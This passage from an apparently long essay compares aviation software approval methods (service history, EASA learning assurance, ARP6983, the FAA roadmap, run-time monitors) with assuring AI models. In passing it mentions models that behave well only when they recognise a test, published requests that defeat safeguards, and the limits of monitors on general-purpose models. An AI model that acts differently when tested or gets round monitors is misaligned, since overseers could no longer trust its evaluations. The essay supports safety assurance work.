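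Such objectives would still be missing even if a government gave METR a veto. Cotra argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, since they don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. An assessor with a veto but no agreed criteria would be in much the same position as the certifiers who judged reverse engineering case by case.

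## Ways to approve software without recovering its design

An applicant who lacks evidence about software can reverse engineer it, but can also argue from its service record, the care taken in developing it, or safeguards that limit what it can do. These arguments don't require knowing how the software works inside, which makes them attractive for neural networks.

### Product service history

Suppose the gear warning horn has flown on military aircraft for ten years without a fault report, and a passenger jet maker wants to use it. The company that wrote the software has closed and its records are lost. Under DO-178B, the jet maker can offer those ten years, known as product service history, as an alternative way to meet one or more of the standard's objectives. *Software Service History Report*, a study for the FAA (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), describes product service history as a continuous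 period in which the software ran in a known environment while someone recorded its failures.

Section 12.3.5 of DO-178B contains the conditions, which include these:

- **Same configuration.** The applicant must know which version was running throughout. Otherwise nobody can match a fault to a version or calculate a failure rate, and Ferrell and Ferrell see no way round this.
- **Reliable error reporting.** Users must have reported problems, and someone must have kept the reports. Ferrell and Ferrell warn that vendors have an interest in not publishing them all.
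- **Similar environment.** The planned use must be close enough to the past use for the record to be relevant.
- **Enough hours.** The applicant must justify how they counted the hours, including the number of copies in service and what counted as normal operation.

Ten years of service without reported problems could still be inadequate evidence for approving the software. Pilots may have ignored a horn that sounded at the wrong moment without reporting it. The military aircraft that ran the software may never have used mode 7, in which a forgotten branch of the code silences the horn. Applicants may therefore have to identify the parts of the software that did not run in normal service and verify them separately.

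Because of the condition about environment, applicants can't count hours from different environments towards a failure rate for the new one, even though use in many environments exposes more hidden faults. A known safety problem matters on the new aircraft if the old environment was similar, and if it wasn't, the history provides little evidence.

Ferrell and Ferrell found that approving software based on its service history, though apparently simple, had proved "extremely problematic" in practice. A committee working on ground systems tried to set minimum durations of service for different levels of criticality but couldn't agree, partly because some members didn't regard software reliability as a mature field. For electronic hardware at Levels A and B, DO-254 requires additional design assurance even when the applicant claims service experience.

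### How many failure-free hours are enough

The number of hours is a serious obstacle by itself. Suppose software fails at a constant average rate of p per hour, and its failures are independent of each other. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). To have confidence C that the true rate is no higher than p, the applicant needs a run so long that software with that rate would probably have failed:

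e^(−pT) ≤ 1 − C, so T ≥ −ln(1 − C) / p.

For 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. The table applies this value to the tolerable rates for each level, using Rushby's illustrative fleet of 100 aircraft, which flies 300,000 hours a year.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (Level C) | 460,000 | about 18 months |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (Level B) | 46 million | about 150 years |
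| 10⁻⁹ per hour (Level A) | 4.6 billion | about 15,000 years |

Even a fleet of 5,000 aircraft would need about 300 years to reach 4.6 billion hours. A single failure would raise the required total to about 6.6 billion. Fixing the fault would change the software, so engineers would need enough new service to show that the fix worked and caused no new problems.

DO-178B's ordinary objectives don't require this calculation because they concern correctness rather than failure rates. An applicant who relies on service history alone has no such evidence of correctness and must support the whole claim with service hours. This is feasible at Level C but not at Level A.

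### What the use of AI models could show

Popular AI models can accumulate hours of use much faster than aircraft. If 100 million people each used one version of a model for an hour a day, that version would reach 4.6 billion hours in 46 days. A version could therefore reach that total even if its developer replaced it after a few months.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The developer may freeze the model's weights but still change its standing instructions and tools. Users also keep finding new tasks for the model, and a good record of answering history questions is weak evidence of how well it would run a company's payroll.

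Error reporting is probably the weakest point. A pilot can hear a horn that sounds at the wrong time, but someone who receives a plausible wrong answer may never notice the error. To be 99% confident that a model gives no more than one harmful answer per million requests, a developer needs 4.6 million requests without a harmful answer. A popular model could handle that many in a day, but someone has to judge the answers, and at one minute each this would take a person about 38 working years. Another AI model could judge them, but the developer would then need to know how often that model misses harmful answers.

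The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. If someone finds and publishes a request that defeats a model's safeguards, the rate can jump overnight, and every copy of the model will have the same weakness.

Unlike the tests in the previous section, service history comes from real use, so it can reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But a model might still misbehave only in a rare situation that has not come up yet. Heavy use could support at most a modest claim about a frozen version doing a common task whose failures are obvious.

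### EASA's learning assurance

Authorities have so far proposed to judge trained networks mainly by how developers train and test them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA defines this as the planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements, be robust, and generalise, meaning that it performs well on inputs it didn't see in training.

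System requirements still come first, as in an ordinary project. Below that level, the evidence concerns data and training instead of requirements traced down to code. For a network that recognises runways in camera images, developers would check that the labels are correct and that the images cover the conditions the aircraft will meet, such as rain and low sun. They would then test the network on images held out of training.

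Developers can use the result to put a limit on the error rate for new images. If the network gets 50 of 10,000 test images wrong, its observed error rate is 0.5%. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives 99% confidence that the true rate is no higher than

0.005 + √(4.6 / 20,000) ≈ 0.020,

or about 2%. This holds only if the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the test images. If the tests contained no snow, the bound says nothing about snow.

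EASA accepts that the parts of a design that depend on learning need different methods from ordinary requirements-based development. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one layer to the next. The agency therefore asks for evidence that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions the system is meant for. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the latest proposed concept paper, EASA calls the description of these conditions a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is weak because knowing that an output occurred in permitted weather doesn't explain why the network produced it.

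EASA asks for two types of explanation. Pilots and other users need understandable information about how the system reached a result. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need information that makes the model itself interpretable. Interpretability research could supply some of the second type, as the work on the vision-based landing system tries to do. But EASA asks developers to open the "black box" only "as much as practicable", and has separate measures for the risk that remains when they can't.

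The agency limits that risk by restricting where applicants can use machine learning. Under the 2024 paper, it would initially confine networks trained on labelled examples to Level C or below, and systems trained on unlabelled data to Level D. EASA also warns that current technology may be unable to meet some of its objectives.

These proposals were still incomplete in late 2026. In November 2025, EASA published a first notice proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper lists the first notice but not a second. A third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and more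 advanced automation, but it was still a proposal in September.

### The joint industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, standards bodies based in America and Europe, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee's presentation of a draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the same gap as this comparison. People can't directly understand a complex learned design, and engineers can't directly trace its low-level details to the functions the aircraft needs.

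The draft treats one or more models, together with the data processing they need, as a single component. Engineers set requirements for the component's performance, its data and the development process, but the presentation includes no step for recovering its internal design. The committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That description would fit ordinary avionics poorly, because working code there must also trace to a requirement.

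The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Applicants can't use it above Level C. After a ballot closed in April 2025, the committee had about 1,800 comments to address and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

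### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) is a plan rather than a set of objectives. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA gives priority to learned AI and expects developers to assure every new version before using it.

The roadmap treats the trained network, which is a mathematical function, separately from the code that runs it. Ordinary methods work for the code. In the invented horn network, a reviewer can trace the line that computes the score to the network's formula and check that the program uses the right weights. But no requirement explains why training set the altitude weight to −0.0198. The FAA treats the learned network as its own lower-level requirements, and says that existing guidance on traceability "cannot be extended to an AI system".

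The FAA does not rely on methods for explaining a network's internal dynamics because it holds that nothing beyond the network's inputs and outputs can explain them. This is too strong, because researchers have explained much of what happens inside some small networks, such as one that does modular addition. The roadmap's example of a large network has only thousands of weights. Still, a method that works for addition may not work for camera images, so the FAA has good reason not to rely on such methods yet.

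As a possible replacement for traceability, the FAA is studying three "overarching properties":

- Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people actually want.
- Correctness means that the system does what the definition calls for.
- Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond what the definition requires has no unacceptable effect.

The mode 7 branch would fail the test of innocuity. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, and it is also the property that knowledge of a network's internals would help most to establish. The agency lists explainability as a research topic but doesn't require it.

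In July 2024, the FAA thought that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It planned to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026, but their publication is unconfirmed. It set no date for formal advisory circulars. Meanwhile, it agrees on criteria with each applicant in project-specific papers.

| | Status in late 2026 | Highest level | What engineers can trace | Explanation of the network |
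|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Guidance, with further proposals | C at first | Requirements for the trained component, its data and its operating conditions | As much as practicable |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | C | Requirements for the component's performance, data and development | No step for recovering the design |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | No fixed limit, but low levels first | Running code to the trained network | Research topic |

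None of the three asks an applicant to recover the network's internal design.

### Limiting a network with a monitor

Engineers can also assume that a network will sometimes be wrong and prevent its mistakes from causing harm. A simpler program, called a run-time monitor, checks whether the system is staying within safe limits, and a backup takes over if it isn't. Engineers write the monitor and the backup from requirements, so both can go through ordinary certification.

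In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated monitors that kept an aircraft safe while it taxied using a neural network, despite defects in the network.

Some invented numbers show what such a monitor needs to know. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second and must stay within 15 metres of the centreline. The backup is to brake, which takes half a second to start and then slows the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second. The aircraft will roll 5 metres before it starts to slow and another 25 metres before it stops. If it is heading 10° away from the centreline, it will move sideways by

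30 × sin 10° ≈ 5.2 metres.

The monitor must therefore start braking before the aircraft is 9.8 metres from the centreline, or 7.8 metres if the position sensor can be wrong by 2 metres. At 30°, the aircraft would move 15 metres sideways, so the monitor would have to check heading as well as position.

This calculation doesn't use the network's weights. It depends on a definite boundary, a way to measure the aircraft's position without the network, and a backup that is always safe. The FAA asks why engineers don't use the backup as the main system if it can guarantee safety. For taxiing, they can't because the backup keeps the aircraft safe by stopping it.

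A monitor also makes the hours more manageable. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such mistake in 100,000. The combined rate is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

By the earlier formula, 46,000 failure-free hours would support the network's figure, and the fleet of 100 aircraft could fly them in about eight weeks. The engineers would still need strong evidence for the monitor's figure, and they could multiply the two figures only if the monitor's misses were unrelated to the network's mistakes. If both used the same camera, for example, fog could cause the network to make a mistake and the monitor to miss it.

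Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also relies on "architectural mitigation", which means designing the surrounding system to limit harm. It says that AI differs from ordinary software especially in its low-level requirements and their verification, and it can't yet prescribe a solution without this mitigation.

Some aviation tasks are much harder to monitor than taxiing. If a network detects other aircraft in camera images, a monitor can catch a missed aircraft only if it has another way to detect that aircraft. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, considers a monitor that flags images unlike the training data. This could warn the crew about unfamiliar conditions, but the network might also miss an aircraft in an image that resembles the training data.

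### Monitors for a general-purpose model

Some limits on a general-purpose AI model are as easy to specify as the edge of a taxiway. An ordinary program can stop a coding assistant from changing files outside one folder, or refuse any payment above $100, without anyone having to understand the model.

Most of what people want from such a model has no boundary this clear. The program that protects the folder can't detect security flaws in the code inside it, and a monitor that could reliably find every flaw would be about as hard to build as a perfect coding assistant. The payment limit wouldn't stop the model from paying a fraudulent invoice for $90, or from paying it 50 times. Engineers could add a daily limit, but they would have to think of each harmful combination in advance.

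An AI model may also have no safe backup. Stopping is usually safe for a taxiing aircraft, but refusing to answer an urgent medical question could hurt someone. AI developers often use a second neural network to look for harmful requests or answers. This can reduce harm, but the monitor needs the same kind of assurance as the model it checks, because it is also a trained network.

### Whether authorities have made reconstruction unnecessary

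On one reading of these proposals, aviation authorities have already decided that narrow networks don't need to be reverse engineered. They know that trained networks break the usual chain of requirements, and they are preparing to approve some anyway. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European applications to be runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. If good data, testing and limits on use are enough for these systems, researchers who insist on a full account of every network are asking for more than aviation does.

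This reading describes the proposals correctly but overstates what they show. EASA and the joint committee both go no higher than Level C for now, whereas most of the code in Verocel's reverse engineering projects was Level A. Reconstruction has therefore helped to win approval for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and the substitutes haven't yet been accepted for such software. The authorities also dropped the requirement for a traceable internal design partly because nobody could meet it, which doesn't show that it adds nothing to safety.

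On the other reading, the substitutes work only because the task has clear bounds. Service history is useful only if the new environment resembles the old one. Learning assurance requires a description of the operating conditions, so that developers can check whether their data covers them. A monitor requires a definite limit and a safe backup. A model that people can ask to do almost anything does not meet these conditions, however carefully its developer trained it.

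EASA seems to accept that the bounds on a model can come from how people use it. According to mefby, its latest proposal treats artificial general intelligence as beyond what authorities can currently certify, but includes large language models under strict limits on criticality. Suppose an airline uses a general language model only to turn written weather reports into a fixed set of codes. Developers could collect representative reports, measure the model's error rate on them and have an ordinary program reject invalid codes. That evidence would no longer be enough if the airline let the same model reroute flights.
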